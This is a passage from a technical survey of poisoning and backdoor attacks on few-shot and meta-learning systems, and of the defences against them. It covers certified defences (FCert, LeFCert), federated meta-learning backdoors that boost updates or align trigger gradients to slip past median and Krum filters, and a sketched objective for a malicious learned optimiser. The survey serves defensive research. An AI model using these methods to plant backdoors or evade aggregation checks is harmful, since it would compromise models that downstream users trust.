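In the experiments with ADML and adversarial querying, resistance to small pixel changes did carry over to new classes, at least in part. This may be because the network only has to give similar features to two nearly identical pictures, which it can do without knowing what they show. But to resist a bad choice of photographs, it must give similar features to quite different pictures of the same unfamiliar thing.

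*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) proposes a stricter kind of training, in which the outer objective is the ordinary loss plus an upper bound on the loss that any permitted poisoning could cause. The outer loop therefore trades performance against robustness. The bound covers permitted attacks that a search would miss. But the objective is averaged over the data distributions available in meta-training, so a learner could still be vulnerable to poisoning on a task unlike them.

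### A rule with a proof

Another approach is to leave the feature network alone and change how the classifier uses the support set, so that a few bad examples provably cannot change the answer. The certified poisoning size measures how many bad examples an answer can withstand. For a test photograph x and a support set D, it is the largest T for which

prediction(x; D) = prediction(x; D′) for every D′ that differs from D in at most T examples

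Wang, Zou and Jia (2024), in *FCert*, presented the first defence of this kind for few-shot classification. They assume an attacker who knows the support set, the rule and the feature network, and who can replace T examples with any pictures and labels. The only restriction is that each class must keep K examples, because the user decides how many to collect. They count T either as the number of altered examples in each class or as the total across all classes.

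One extreme example can drag a prototypical network's class average anywhere. FCert instead measures the distance from the test photograph to each support photograph separately. For each class it sorts the K distances from smallest to largest, d₁ to d_K, discards the K′ smallest and the K′ largest, and averages the rest:

R = (d_(K′+1) + … + d_(K−K′)) / (K − 2K′)

FCert predicts the class with the smallest R. The user chooses K′, which must be less than half of K. By default, FCert discards as many distances as this limit allows, so with five examples only the median remains.

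The proof works out the most that an attacker can do to R. Suppose FCert predicts class A. The attacker wants A to look far away and can alter T of its photographs, where T is no more than K′. The best move is to take the T nearest photographs and push them out as far as the farthest one. Altering some other photograph instead would leave a small distance in the list, so it cannot give a larger R. Pushing photographs out less far cannot help either, and pushing them out further changes nothing, because the trimming discards them. The average therefore slides T places up the original sorted list:

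largest possible R for A = (d_(K′+1+T) + … + d_(K−K′+T)) / (K − 2K′)

By the same argument, the attacker can make a rival class look closer by shifting its average T places down. If A's largest possible R is below every rival's smallest possible R, no attack of that size can change the prediction.

### A certificate by hand

In a task with five photographs per class, a test photograph might be at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from the photographs of class A, and 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 from those of class B, the next-closest class. FCert discards the two smallest and two largest distances for each class and compares the medians that remain, 3 and 7.

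| Altered photographs in each class | Largest possible median for A | Smallest possible median for B | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | Yes |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | No, a tie |

The certified poisoning size is 1 altered photograph if the limit applies to each class separately, and 2 if it applies to the total, because the attacker must then divide the alterations between A and B. Putting both into A gives 5 for A and 7 for B, putting both into B gives 3 and 5, and splitting them gives 4 and 6, so A wins every time. With three alterations, the attacker could put all of them into A and control its median completely.

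An average of the distances would fail much sooner. If the attacker moved A's nearest photograph from a distance of 1 to 100, A's average would rise from 3 to 22.8, above B's average of 7, while A's median would rise only to 4.

Wang and colleagues also prove that their calculation is tight, meaning that some attack with one more alteration than the certified size, T*, changes the prediction or forces a tie. The attacker wouldn't need special images in this example, because copies of A's farthest photograph and B's nearest one would produce the tie in the last row.

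The definition applies whether one starts from the clean support set or the poisoned one, which matters because a user usually has a set that someone may already have poisoned. The user can calculate T* from that set. If the attacker altered no more than T* examples, the prediction is the same as the clean set would have given. But the user still has to guess how many examples the attacker could have altered.

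A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test photographs that the classifier labels correctly and certifies against up to T alterations. No attack within that limit can reduce accuracy on the test photographs below this share.

The trimming adds almost no computing time. Wang and colleagues measured 0.36 milliseconds per test photograph for FCert, against 0.34 for a prototypical network, and found similar accuracy without an attack. They also ran real attacks on a version of FCert with 15 bird species, 15 photographs of each and five distances trimmed from each end. Accuracy was 98.0% on clean data and 94.0% with four altered photographs in every class. It fell to 53.6% with six, one more than the number trimmed from each end, and to zero with eight, a majority of each class.

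### Adding the names of the classes

FCert uses only pictures, but models such as CLIP can also compare a picture's features with those of a phrase like "a photo of a snail". LeFCert, the method in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (October 2025), uses the class names in such phrases as evidence, and an attacker who poisons photographs cannot alter those names.

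For each class, LeFCert adds a second term to FCert's trimmed sum of distances. This term is the distance between the test photograph and the class name, multiplied by a trimmed average of the distances between the support photographs and that name. The attacker can influence the average but not the distance from the test photograph to the name. LeFCert trims both sets of distances and bounds both terms as FCert does. The attacker again has full knowledge and can alter any T support examples in total.

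The table gives certified accuracy on five-way tasks with ten photographs per class, measured on 500 test photographs from each collection. TieredImageNet is a large collection of ImageNet photographs.

| Altered examples in total | FCert, CIFAR-FS | LeFCert, CIFAR-FS | FCert, tieredImageNet | LeFCert, tieredImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 99% | 88% | 99% |
| 1 | 80% | 99% | 82% | 96% |
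| 2 | 72% | 99% | 76% | 93% |
| 3 | 61% | 96% | 64% | 85% |
| 4 | 37% | 90% | 49% | 71% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each column comes from a single draw of five classes and one support set, so another draw could give rather different figures. FCert's figure would still drop to zero at five alterations, because the attacker can put all five into one class and so alter half of its examples.

The names clearly help, but it is less clear how much the photographs still contribute. CLIP can classify pictures from the names alone, without a support set. Poisoning the photographs cannot affect such a classifier, so its certified accuracy would equal its ordinary accuracy for any T. The table does not include this classifier, so it does not show whether LeFCert is better than ignoring the photographs. For ordinary things such as snails and telephones, it may not be much better.

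Class names help less when they carry less information. LeFCert's tests also covered Cora, a network of research papers sorted by topic, using a model that matches parts of such networks with text. On Cora, FCert certified 31% of predictions against three alterations and LeFCert certified 37%. A factory that sorts parts into "defect type 3" and "defect type 7" might gain nothing from LeFCert, because those names don't describe the defects.

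FCert's advantage over older certified methods is also uncertain. Deep partition aggregation (DPA) splits the support set into separate groups, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote, so each altered example can corrupt only one vote. Wang and colleagues found FCert consistently better than DPA, but a smaller test in the LeFCert study, with 50 photographs per collection, gave mixed results. With three altered examples, FCert led by 72% to 60% on CIFAR-FS, but the two tied at 66% on birds. With one altered example, DPA led on birds by 92% to 88%, a difference of two photographs.

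### Limits of the certificates

FCert can protect against at most K′ alterations, where K′ must be less than half of K, the number of examples per class. It can therefore certify no alterations with one or two examples per class, one with three or four, two with five, and four with ten. The certificates cover the fewest alterations when examples are scarce, which is when few-shot learning is most useful.

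The LeFCert-LD variant exceeds the halfway limit by assuming the attacker makes only tiny changes to each picture. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, cleans each copy with an image-generating model and averages their features, so a small change to the picture can shift the average only slightly. On tieredImageNet, it certified 48% of predictions against seven alterations, while FCert and basic LeFCert certified none. Against three alterations, it certified 74%, compared with 92% for basic LeFCert. LeFCert-LD took about an hour to run ten small tasks, while basic LeFCert took five and a half seconds.

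LeFCert-LD covers only very small changes to a picture. The total change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, can be at most 0.1. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, and the attacker spreads the change evenly over a 224×224 colour picture, each value can move by only about 0.00026. Oldewage and colleagues let their attacker move each value by 0.05, nearly 200 times as much.

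All these guarantees also depend on a clean feature network. Wang and colleagues assume that a trusted company supplies it and leave compromised networks to future work. If someone has planted a backdoor in the network, the distances may be wrong, and the certificate would then guarantee that a wrong answer is stable. FCert also does not protect against an attacker who alters the test photograph itself. Wang and colleagues suggest combining it with a certified defence against such evasion.

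Another limit is that FCert understates its own robustness, because it certifies each test photograph separately, as though the attacker could prepare a new poisoned support set for each. In practice, one poisoned set has to work against every photograph the classifier is later given. A further variant, LeFCert-C, partly accounts for this. It tries every way of dividing T alterations among the classes, counts how many test photographs would lose their certificate under each, and reports the worst total. With four alterations on tieredImageNet, certified accuracy rises from 71% to 85%. The higher figure is still cautious, because LeFCert-C fixes only the number of examples altered in each class and assumes the worst possible alterations for each test photograph.

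FCert and LeFCert also require a learner that compares distances between fixed features, so they do not cover MAML, which changes its weights by gradient descent. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) offers certificates for any model trained with gradient methods such as Adam, without changing the training algorithm. In principle these could cover MAML's inner loop, but the bounds would probably be loose because MAML deliberately learns starting weights that are sensitive to small updates.

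Certification has since extended to systems that generate text. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) argues for certifying that poisoning cannot cause particular harmful changes, because a guarantee that nothing changes is often the wrong goal. In its example, an agent proposes to transfer money to a client, and many wordings of its answer would be harmless. The paper's defence, like DPA, trains on separate parts of the data and combines the results. In practical backdoor tests, it cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

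## Can an attacker corrupt what is learned across many tasks?

FCert and LeFCert rely on the feature network being uncorrupted, and that network often comes from meta-training. If an attacker has corrupted it, even a clean support set won't protect users who adapt from it. The damage is also harder to repair. A user who finds a doctored photograph can replace it, but a corrupted θ may need new meta-training, and every classifier already adapted from it keeps its faults.

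The attacker's main obstacle is that thousands of clean tasks dilute the poisoned ones, but federated learning removes much of this protection. In federated learning, many users train a shared model. In each round, a server sends the current parameters to some users, who train on their private data and return only the change in the parameters. The server then combines these changes. In federated meta-learning, the shared model is θ, and users run the outer loop on their own tasks, such as recognising their friends' faces. An attacker who joins may supply a third of a round's updates, and the server never sees the tasks that produced them.

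### One malicious update

Chen, Golubchik and Paolieri (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning*, tried this in a federation of four users, one of whom was the attacker. All four ran Reptile, and the server used three users' updates in each round. The honest users first trained θ to a good standard, and the server then picked the attacker for exactly one round.

The attacker wanted later classifiers to mistake one class for another. On miniImageNet, the target class was the arctic fox and the backdoor class was the yawl, a sailing boat. The attacker ran Reptile like everyone else, but some of the images labelled "arctic fox" in their tasks were yawls with a visual pattern added. The other four classes in each task were ordinary, so that θ would still work normally. If the attack succeeds, a user who adapts θ to a task that includes arctic foxes, using only genuine photographs,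 gets a classifier that labels a yawl with the pattern as an arctic fox.

Before sending the update, the attacker multiplied it by three. If the server gives three updates u₁, u₂ and u₃ equal weight, its rule is

θ_new = θ + (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)/3

The attacker has trained a poisoned model θ_a and sends u₃ = 3(θ_a − θ). The threes cancel, which leaves

θ_new = θ_a + (u₁ + u₂)/3

The honest users had nearly finished training, so u₁ and u₂ were presumably small, and the new shared model was roughly the attacker's own.

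Chen and colleagues tested the attack on miniImageNet and on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. A journal version, *Defending Against Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning* (Chen, Babakniya and colleagues, 2022), added CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The table gives the share of marked images that the adapted classifiers assigned to the target class. These include images the attacker had trained on and others the researchers had held back.

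| Collection | Attacker's images, after the attack | Attacker's images, after further clean rounds | Held-out images, after the attack | Held-out images, after further clean rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot (50 clean rounds) | 78% | 50% | 77% | 50% |
| miniImageNet (100 clean rounds) | 74% | 68% | 55% | 48% |
| CelebA (100 clean rounds) | 98% | 73% | 90% | 67% |

On CelebA, with a federation of eight users, the success rate on the attacker's images was again 98% after the attack and still 85% after 100 clean rounds.

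The attacker sent only one update, but on miniImageNet it trained on 150,000 small tasks to prepare it, while an honest user trained on 100 per round. The attack was also easier to notice on miniImageNet, where accuracy on new classes dropped from 60% to 50%. A server that tracked accuracy would probably catch that. Accuracy stayed above 98% on Omniglot and around 85% on CelebA. The backdoor matters only to users whose own task includes the target class.

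Having correctly labelled yawls in the honest users' meta-training data hardly helped. The attack's success rate on the attacker's images was 76% after the attack and 69% after 100 clean rounds. When the victim's support set also contained correctly labelled yawls, the rates fell to 65% and 55%.

### Why fine-tuning left the backdoor in place

Adapting a MAML or Reptile model retrains it on clean examples, but Chen and colleagues found that the backdoor usually still worked, even when each honest user took 500 gradient steps on correctly labelled examples instead of the usual 50. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on Omniglot, and success on the attacker's images stayed at about 75% on miniImageNet. Attack success fell by roughly 10 percentage points on Omniglot and 20 on miniImageNet when the support set included genuine examples of the backdoor class.

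They do not explain this result, but a short calculation suggests a reason. Let L_b be the loss on marked images when the attacker's label counts as correct, so that a low L_b means a working backdoor. After one small gradient step on clean data, it is about

L_b(w − η g_c) ≈ L_b(w) − η (g_c · g_b)

Here w is the classifier's parameters, η is the step size, g_c is the gradient on the clean examples and g_b is the gradient of L_b. Clean training therefore weakens the backdoor only if the dot product g_c · g_b is negative, which means the two gradients oppose each other.

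A support set without yawls does not directly contradict "marked yawls are foxes". The clean gradient also shrinks towards zero once the classifier fits its twenty-five photographs, so several hundred extra steps may barely move the parameters.

Reptile favours starting points where a task's gradients agree, which may strengthen the backdoor because the attacker's tasks mixed real foxes with marked yawls under one label. This would favour a θ from which learning about real foxes also helps the classifier learn that marked yawls are foxes, so an honest user's fox photographs would reinforce the backdoor. This is conjecture, since the study reports no such gradients, but it fits the finding that correctly labelled yawls in the support set helped most, as they are the only examples that directly counter the backdoor.

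### Keeping the decision on the user's machine

Chen and colleagues also proposed a defence that each user can run alone. The user first blends θ with fresh random weights:

θ′ = 0.3 θ + 0.7 θ_random

This damages the backdoor along with everything else θ has learned. The user then replaces the model's final layer with a matching network, which compares the features of a new image with those of each support photograph and gives the most similar ones the most weight in choosing the label. The user first trains the settings of this comparison on the support set, then trains them together with the feature network. The attacker cannot poison the comparison settings through the federation because users never share them.

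With this defence, the attack's success rate fell to about 20% on both Omniglot and miniImageNet, no better than chance. Accuracy on new classes stayed above 96% on Omniglot but fell to about 35% on miniImageNet, compared with 50% after the attack and 60% before it, so on miniImageNet the defence reduced accuracy more than the attack had.

Chen, Babakniya and colleagues found the defence weaker on faces, where it reduced the attack's success rate only from about 100% to about 50%. When they tested the parts of the defence separately on Omniglot, random blending worked almost as well with ordinary fine-tuning as with the matching network. On miniImageNet, blending reduced the success rate to 30% with fine-tuning and 20% with the matching network. Much of the benefit therefore comes from partly erasing θ. When users kept 60% of the trained weights instead of 30%, the defence removed the backdoor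 on miniImageNet but not on Omniglot, and on CelebA the attack still succeeded about 90% of the time. A user who does not know the trigger has no obvious way to choose the right proportion.

A simpler defence worked better, but it runs on the server, which takes the median of the proposed changes to each parameter instead of their average. A boosted update therefore has little effect, as does one extreme distance in FCert. On miniImageNet and CelebA, this defence blocked the attack with a minor loss of accuracy.

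However, the server has to see each user's update to compute a median, and updates can reveal the data behind them. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined update, avoids this leak but prevents the server from computing a median. *Meta Federated Learning* (2021) proposes a framework that keeps secure aggregation and makes existing backdoor defences more effective than they are in the standard set-up. Despite its title, the paper is about a variant of ordinary federated learning rather than meta-learning.

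### Attacks that blend in

The median works so well here because a boosted update stands out from the others. Lyu, Han and colleagues (*Lurking in the shadows*, 2024) built PFedBA, an attack whose updates do not stand out. They tested it on ten methods of personalised federated learning, in which users adapt a shared model to their own data. One of these methods, Per-FedAvg, runs MAML across the users. The federation had 100 users, 10 of them malicious, and the server picked 10 users at random each round.

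The table gives success rates on honest users' adapted models for a version of Per-FedAvg that approximates MAML's outer update to reduce computation. N-BaIoT contains network traffic from household devices, and the other three datasets contain images.

| Collection | Poisoned updates multiplied by 20 | Ordinary poisoned updates | PFedBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.6% | 33.2% | 99.3% |
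| CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 89.5% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.4% | 93.0% | 100% |
| N-BaIoT | 29.6% | 75.7% | 93.7% |

Boosting did badly, and its 10.6% on Fashion-MNIST is about what a model gives with no attack. The success of a single boosted update among four users therefore does not automatically carry over to a larger federation. But attackers who take part repeatedly seem not to need boosting, since ordinary poisoned updates did well on three of the four datasets.

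PFedBA keeps adjusting the trigger to bring the backdoor gradient g_b as close as possible to the clean gradient g_c. When the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, so by the formula above, an honest user's clean fine-tuning strengthens the backdoor. Lyu and colleagues give the same reason for the design.

The alignment also makes poisoned updates look like honest ones, so they are harder to filter out. Trimmed mean is a defence that discards the most extreme values for each parameter before averaging, and Multi-Krum keeps only the updates that lie closest to the others. On Fashion-MNIST, ordinary poisoned updates succeeded 15.6% of the time against trimmed mean and 10.5% against Multi-Krum, while PFedBA succeeded 98.6% and 99.1% of the time.

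Two features of the tests make the attack look stronger than it might be elsewhere. The trigger covered 100 of the 784 pixels in a Fashion-MNIST image, so a person would see it. All users also sorted images into the same classes, though in different proportions, so adaptation had less to change than in a few-shot task with new classes.

*Bad-PFL* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that is better at surviving clean training. Its trigger is a faint change, different for every image, that brings out features of the target class and suppresses those of the true class. The model learns to associate those features with the target class from honest users' photographs, so fine-tuning on those photographs does not erase the association. In one system where users share a feature network and keep a private final layer, the attack succeeded 98% of the time before fine-tuning and 97%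 after 45 steps of it. When the server took medians, it still succeeded 77% of the time. On another system, an older attack's success rate fell from 59% to 18% over 45 steps.

The result of Fan and colleagues suggests that keeping the final decision private gives little protection when the trigger works through the shared features. This weakens the case for the matching-network defence, which also keeps the final decision private. They did not test the random blending, which might do better. *You can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) had found that private classifiers strongly resist ordinary backdoors, before presenting an attack designed for such systems. The attack by Fan and colleagues is also close to evasion, because it exploits features that a clean model would learn anyway. They argue that it still counts as a backdoor because the malicious users also train the shared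 model to respond to the trigger.

Defences have improved too. *PFL-ALP* (2025), another method for personalised federated learning, reduced attack success by more than 69.4 percentage points when 30% to 90% of users were malicious, and lowered accuracy by less than 12.4 points. Defences may still weaken over long training. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* describes "backdoor leakage", in which a defence's small errors add up until the model has a backdoor. To counter this, it trains a second "shadow" model alongside the main one.

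An attacker who runs the whole of meta-training, such as a dishonest supplier, does not need this disguise. *Pmeta-TLA* (2026) mixes clean and poisoned tasks in a MAML-style outer loop to put backdoors into speech classifiers. With plain MAML, poisoned samples took part in a far larger share of the weight updates than their share of the data, so a defender who looks only at the proportion of poisoned data can badly underestimate its influence on θ. This imbalance also makes the attack harder to hide, so *Pmeta-TLA* includes poisoned tasks only at set intervals. A supplier could also corrupt the outer objective, or build a starting point that becomes harmful only when fine-tuned.

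### What to do with a task that doesn't fit

The server's median is one answer to the more general problem of how much weight to give tasks that pull θ in a different direction from the rest. Meta-training often includes such tasks.

Suppose θ is a single number and the best starting points for three tasks are 0, 0 and 9. The loss on each task is the squared distance between θ and that task's best starting point. Ordinary meta-training minimises the average loss, which puts θ at the mean, 3. Worst-case training minimises the largest loss, which puts θ halfway between the extremes, at 4.5. Taking the median gives 0.

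| Rule | θ | Loss on each task at 0 | Loss on the task at 9 | θ with 99 tasks at 0 and one at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | 9 | 36 | 0.09 |
| Worst case | 4.5 | 20.25 | 20.25 | 4.5 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 81 | 0 |

If an attacker created the task at 9, the median is clearly the best of these rules. The average shifts a little, and shifts less as honest tasks are added. The worst-case rule gives the attacker the most influence, and adding honest tasks does not reduce it. Under that rule, an attacker who moved the bad task to 90 would move θ to 45.

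But the task at 9 might come from an honest user with an unusual alphabet or a rare disease. The median would then give that user the largest loss, 81. A rule based only on the numbers 0, 0 and 9 cannot distinguish this case from an attack, because the numbers are the same in both.

In *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020) designed their method, TR-MAML, for the honest case. It starts by giving every task equal weight. At each step it moves θ to reduce the weighted loss, then shifts weight towards the tasks with the highest losses. In the three-task example, the task at 9 ends up with half of the total weight. They proved that this also limits the expected loss on new tasks that are mixtures of the training tasks.

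In one experiment comparing MAML with TR-MAML, each of 25 Omniglot alphabets was a task. The learner had to tell apart 20 characters from the same alphabet after seeing one example of each. Ordinary MAML sampled large alphabets more often and learned the rest less well. Its accuracy on the worst training alphabet was 33.9%, compared with 82.4% for TR-MAML. On new alphabets, TR-MAML raised average accuracy from 67.6% to 74.3% and accuracy on the worst alphabet from 49.7% to 58.4%. However, it was less accurate on the common alphabets. Average accuracy on the training alphabets, weighted by how often MAML sampled each one, fell from 99.2% to 92.2%.

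Collins and colleagues did not include malicious tasks in these tests, but the method's objective makes it vulnerable to them. An attacker would not need to design a task carefully. A task with random labels has a high loss whatever θ is, so the task weights would drift towards it, and meta-training would do less and less to improve performance on the honest tasks. The danger depends on who defines the tasks. An attacker who contributes an entire alphabet has far more influence than one who adds a few bad images to one of 25 alphabets.

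Filtering does the opposite of worst-case training. A filter might drop the tasks with the highest losses, on the theory that they are probably bad. In the example above, it would drop the task at 9, and training would settle on 0. On the Omniglot alphabets, it would presumably first drop the one on which MAML reached 33.9%, even though that alphabet had not been poisoned. *Sibai*, a poisoning detector for federated learning built on few-shot learning, reports that existing defences have trouble telling poisoned data from genuine anomalies. A filter may also miss a good backdoor, because a poisoned update like PFedBA's is made to look ordinary.

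One could try to meta-train a learner to handle bad data well, but the meta-training would then need protection from bad data too. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, for instance, assumes that the designer can sample clean data distributions for meta-training.

### A guarantee for linear tasks

A meta-learner can do better than the median or a simple filter if the honest tasks have a known structure. Kong, Somani and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Meta-learning for Mixed Linear Regression with Small Batches*, proved this for a simple family of tasks. In each one, the learner has to predict a number y from a list of d measurements x:

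y = β · x + noise

Each task uses one of k possible sets of coefficients β. Meta-training has to find these k sets. A new task then needs only enough examples to show which set applies. For example, a hospital network might have many small datasets that each follow one of a few patterns.

The attacker can inspect all the data and then replace a fraction α of the tasks with anything at all. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the guarantee is that if

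α ≤ ε/k, for some ε below 1/k³

then with high probability the algorithm finds every version of β to within an error of ε, measured in units of that version's noise.

No algorithm could tolerate a much larger fraction α of corrupted tasks. If the k versions are equally common, each accounts for 1/k of the tasks. An attacker who puts all the corrupted tasks into one version controls about a fraction αk of that version's tasks. When α is about ε/k, this fraction is about ε, which is enough to shift the estimate by an amount of order ε.

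The algorithm first finds the few directions in which the β vectors vary, then sorts the tasks with more examples into k groups, and finally uses the many smaller tasks to refine each group's estimate. The first step uses a filter. Earlier filters of this kind removed so many honest tasks along with the corrupted ones that they tolerated only about 1/k⁸ corruption. Kong and colleagues added a second filter that recovers the honest data the first one removed, which raised the limit for this step to about 1/k⁴.

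The guarantee also needs strong assumptions. The measurements and the noise must follow bell-shaped distributions, the k versions must differ clearly from one another, and none can be too rare. There must be many small tasks and some larger ones, though the larger ones can have as few as about log k examples each. A neural network trained on photographs meets almost none of these conditions.

The tolerated fraction of corrupted tasks is also small. The formula allows up to about one in 16 with two versions and one in 10,000 with ten. These figures ignore the constants, so they show only how quickly the limit shrinks, but an attacker who supplies one of three updates in a round far exceeds both.

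### An outer loop that held up

Poisoning an outer loop does not always work. Neural architecture search automates network design. Its outer loop chooses the layout, such as which operations to use and how to connect them, and its inner loop trains the weights for that layout. In *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off* (2024), Coalson, Wang and colleagues tried to poison the training data so that a representative search algorithm would pick a poor layout. They kept all labels correct and optimised the poisoned examples towards bad layouts they had found in advance. The search was surprisingly robust, and flipping labels at random did more harm than the optimised examples.

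One possible reason is that a layout holds much less information than a full set of weights. Many layouts perform about equally well, so pushing the search from one to another may reduce accuracy only slightly. A user who then trains the chosen layout on clean data also starts with fresh weights. Reptile's θ is a full set of weights, which has plenty of room for a backdoor. The experiment tested only whether poisoning could lower accuracy, not whether an attacker could steer the search towards a layout with a subtler flaw.

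## Could a learned optimiser plant behaviour that the training data do not contain?

A backdoor in Reptile's initial weights reaches users because most of those weights carry over into the finished classifier. A learned optimiser's parameters θ never become part of the model it trains, and the user can delete them when training ends. A malicious optimiser could therefore plant behaviour only through the updates it makes while training the model on clean data.

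As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on a learned optimiser's own weights. The reasons to think one might work come from a benign 2019 experiment and attacks on other parts of the training process.

### Clean pictures, noisy score

Image classifiers often fail on grainy images, and the usual remedy is to add noise to the training images. In *Using learned optimizers to make models robust to input noise*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) instead kept the training images clean and put the noise in the outer objective.

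Their model was a four-layer network that sorts the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. In the inner loop, the learned optimiser trained this network on clean photographs. The outer loop then added random noise of size 0.05, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, to held-out photographs and measured the network's loss on them. It tried small random variations of θ and moved towards those that lowered this loss. During meta-training, the optimiser therefore received gradients only from clean photographs, and the noise could influence it only through the loss measured in the outer loop.

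Metz and colleagues compared the network trained by the learned optimiser with networks trained by Adam, whose step size they tuned for noisy test pictures. On pictures with noise of 0.05, the learned optimiser's network, trained on clean data, had a lower loss than Adam's networks, whether Adam used clean or noisy data. It had a lower loss than Adam's clean-data network at every noise level they tried, but above about 0.08, Adam's noisy-data network did better. The best results came from giving the learned optimiser noisy training pictures, although its meta-training had included none.

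Some of this advantage may come from the learned rule's ability to shrink weights and reduce its step size over time, rather than from the noisy score. Both abilities often help a network generalise, and the version of Adam in the comparison had neither. Metz and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their next experiment included a fairer control, a second learned optimiser that differed only in having a clean score.

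That experiment used nine kinds of corruption, such as blur and changes of contrast. Seven of them appeared in the score during meta-training, and the researchers held back frosted glass and fog. To save computation, they tracked results on only four. With clean training data, the optimiser meta-trained on corrupted pictures beat both the control and Adam on frosted glass and on shot noise, a kind of graininess. The control did better on fog and brightness. The outer objective therefore seemed to give the models some resistance to corruption, even to frosted glass, which had never appeared in the score, but the effect was inconsistent. Putting corrupted pictures in the training data generally helped much more.

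### A malicious outer objective

Let w(N) be the network's weights after the optimiser has trained it on clean data for N steps. For a held-out picture x with the correct label y, the 2019 experiment lowered the average of

L(w(N); n(x), y)

where n adds noise. A malicious supplier could instead lower

J(θ) = average over practice tasks of [ L(w(N); x, y) + λ L(w(N); τ(x), c) ]

Here τ adds a trigger to the picture, c is the label that the attacker wants, and λ sets how much the backdoor counts. The first term keeps the optimiser useful, so that people will want it. The trigger appears only in the supplier's scoring, never in the user's training data.

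We can only infer from the noise experiment whether minimising J would produce a working backdoor, and the two objectives differ. Noise leaves the correct label unchanged, so the optimiser only has to favour, among the many networks that fit CIFAR-10 about equally well, those that react less to small changes in a picture. The backdoor term requires an answer that is wrong for most pictures and that nothing in the training data supports.

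Two papers, neither about sabotage, give good reason to believe that an optimiser can influence which solution a network learns from the same data. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice of optimiser affects the kind of solution a network reaches as well as how fast it gets there, and that researchers should design optimisers to produce properties they want. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) makes a similar point about financial forecasting, where different optimisers can produce different functions even when their test losses are statistically indistinguishable.

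### What a small rule could carry

The optimiser in the noise experiment had only about 600 parameters, shared across every weight in the model. For each weight, it received the gradient, running averages of past gradients over five time spans, the weight's current value, the training step, and the size and overall magnitude of the block of weights it belonged to. It received no images or labels. One layer of 32 units turned the inputs into a direction and a step length.

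A toy example shows that even a rule like this could plant a response to something absent from the data. Suppose a model predicts

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and the right answer is always x₁. The second input, x₂, stands for the trigger and is 0 in every training example. The gradient for w₂ is the model's error times x₂, so it is always zero. Gradient descent brings w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ where it started, say at 0.

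Suppose the update rule also adds 0.01 to any weight whose gradient is zero. After 1,000 steps, w₂ is 10. This doesn't affect the loss on clean data, because x₂ is still 0 there. But on an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the model outputs 11 instead of 1. Changing a weight whose gradient is zero isn't suspicious in itself, because ordinary optimisers often include weight decay, which shrinks every weight at every step.

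A backdoor that turns a chosen trigger into a chosen class is much harder to plant this way. If the toy model had ten classes, it would have ten weights in place of w₂, all with zero gradients. The rule would push them all in roughly the same way, so the ten scores would rise together and the prediction would stay the same. To favour one class, the rule would need an input that distinguishes that class from the others. The rule would also treat every feature missing from the data alike, so the attacker would have no secret trigger. In networks for photographs, each weight in the early layers usually applies across the whole picture, which leaves few weights idle.

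A small rule therefore seems more likely to carry a general bias than a specific trigger. For example, it might make every model it trains oversensitive to unfamiliar inputs. An attacker who knows that a company's classifiers have this weakness could still look for an input that produces the error they want.

This argument weakens as the rule receives more information. The 2019 rule was meta-trained for the same dataset and type of network on which Metz and colleagues tested it, and an attacker who knew a victim's dataset and type of network could tailor a rule far more closely. VeLO also has more information, because it produces a separate small network for each block of weights and receives the model's loss at every step. Even a rule that receives only the gradient can pick up some information it isn't given directly. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that one optimiser they meta-trained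 on handwritten digits used different step sizes in early and late layers. The rule may have been responding to gradient size, which also differed between layers, but they stress that this is only a correlation.

The most direct test would be to minimise J on a small task. This would take little compute, since people have meta-trained useful optimisers in a few GPU-hours.

### Planting a trigger through clean gradients

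An experiment on ordinary training shows that gradients from clean pictures can teach a model to respond to a specific trigger, which removes one doubt about the idea. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors without changing any pictures or labels. Their attacker controls only which training pictures the model receives at each step.

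The attacker computes the gradient that a batch of poisoned pictures would produce. They then draw random batches of genuine pictures until they find one with a similar gradient, and feed that batch to the model. The model's weights change much as they would have with the poisoned batch. On CIFAR-10, the trigger then worked 91% of the time when the attacker had access to the model, and 68% when they had to use a stand-in model. These rates varied between runs by 13 and 19 percentage points, respectively. Ordinary poisoning achieved 99%.

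A sequence of updates that all come from clean data can install a specific backdoor. But the attacker's program had access to the images and the trigger, and it ran a new search for each poisoned batch. A learned optimiser would have to store everything it needed in θ beforehand, and it cannot choose the images.

### Compromised loss code

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, attacked the code that computes the loss. This code is often taken from public projects, and the attacker only has to alter it unnoticed before training begins. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. The stored data stay clean, and the optimiser is a standard one.

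While the model trains, the altered code copies some of the pictures in each batch, adds the trigger and gives the copies the attacker's label. It then returns a mixture of two losses:

loss = α₀ × (loss on the real task) + α₁ × (loss on the backdoor)

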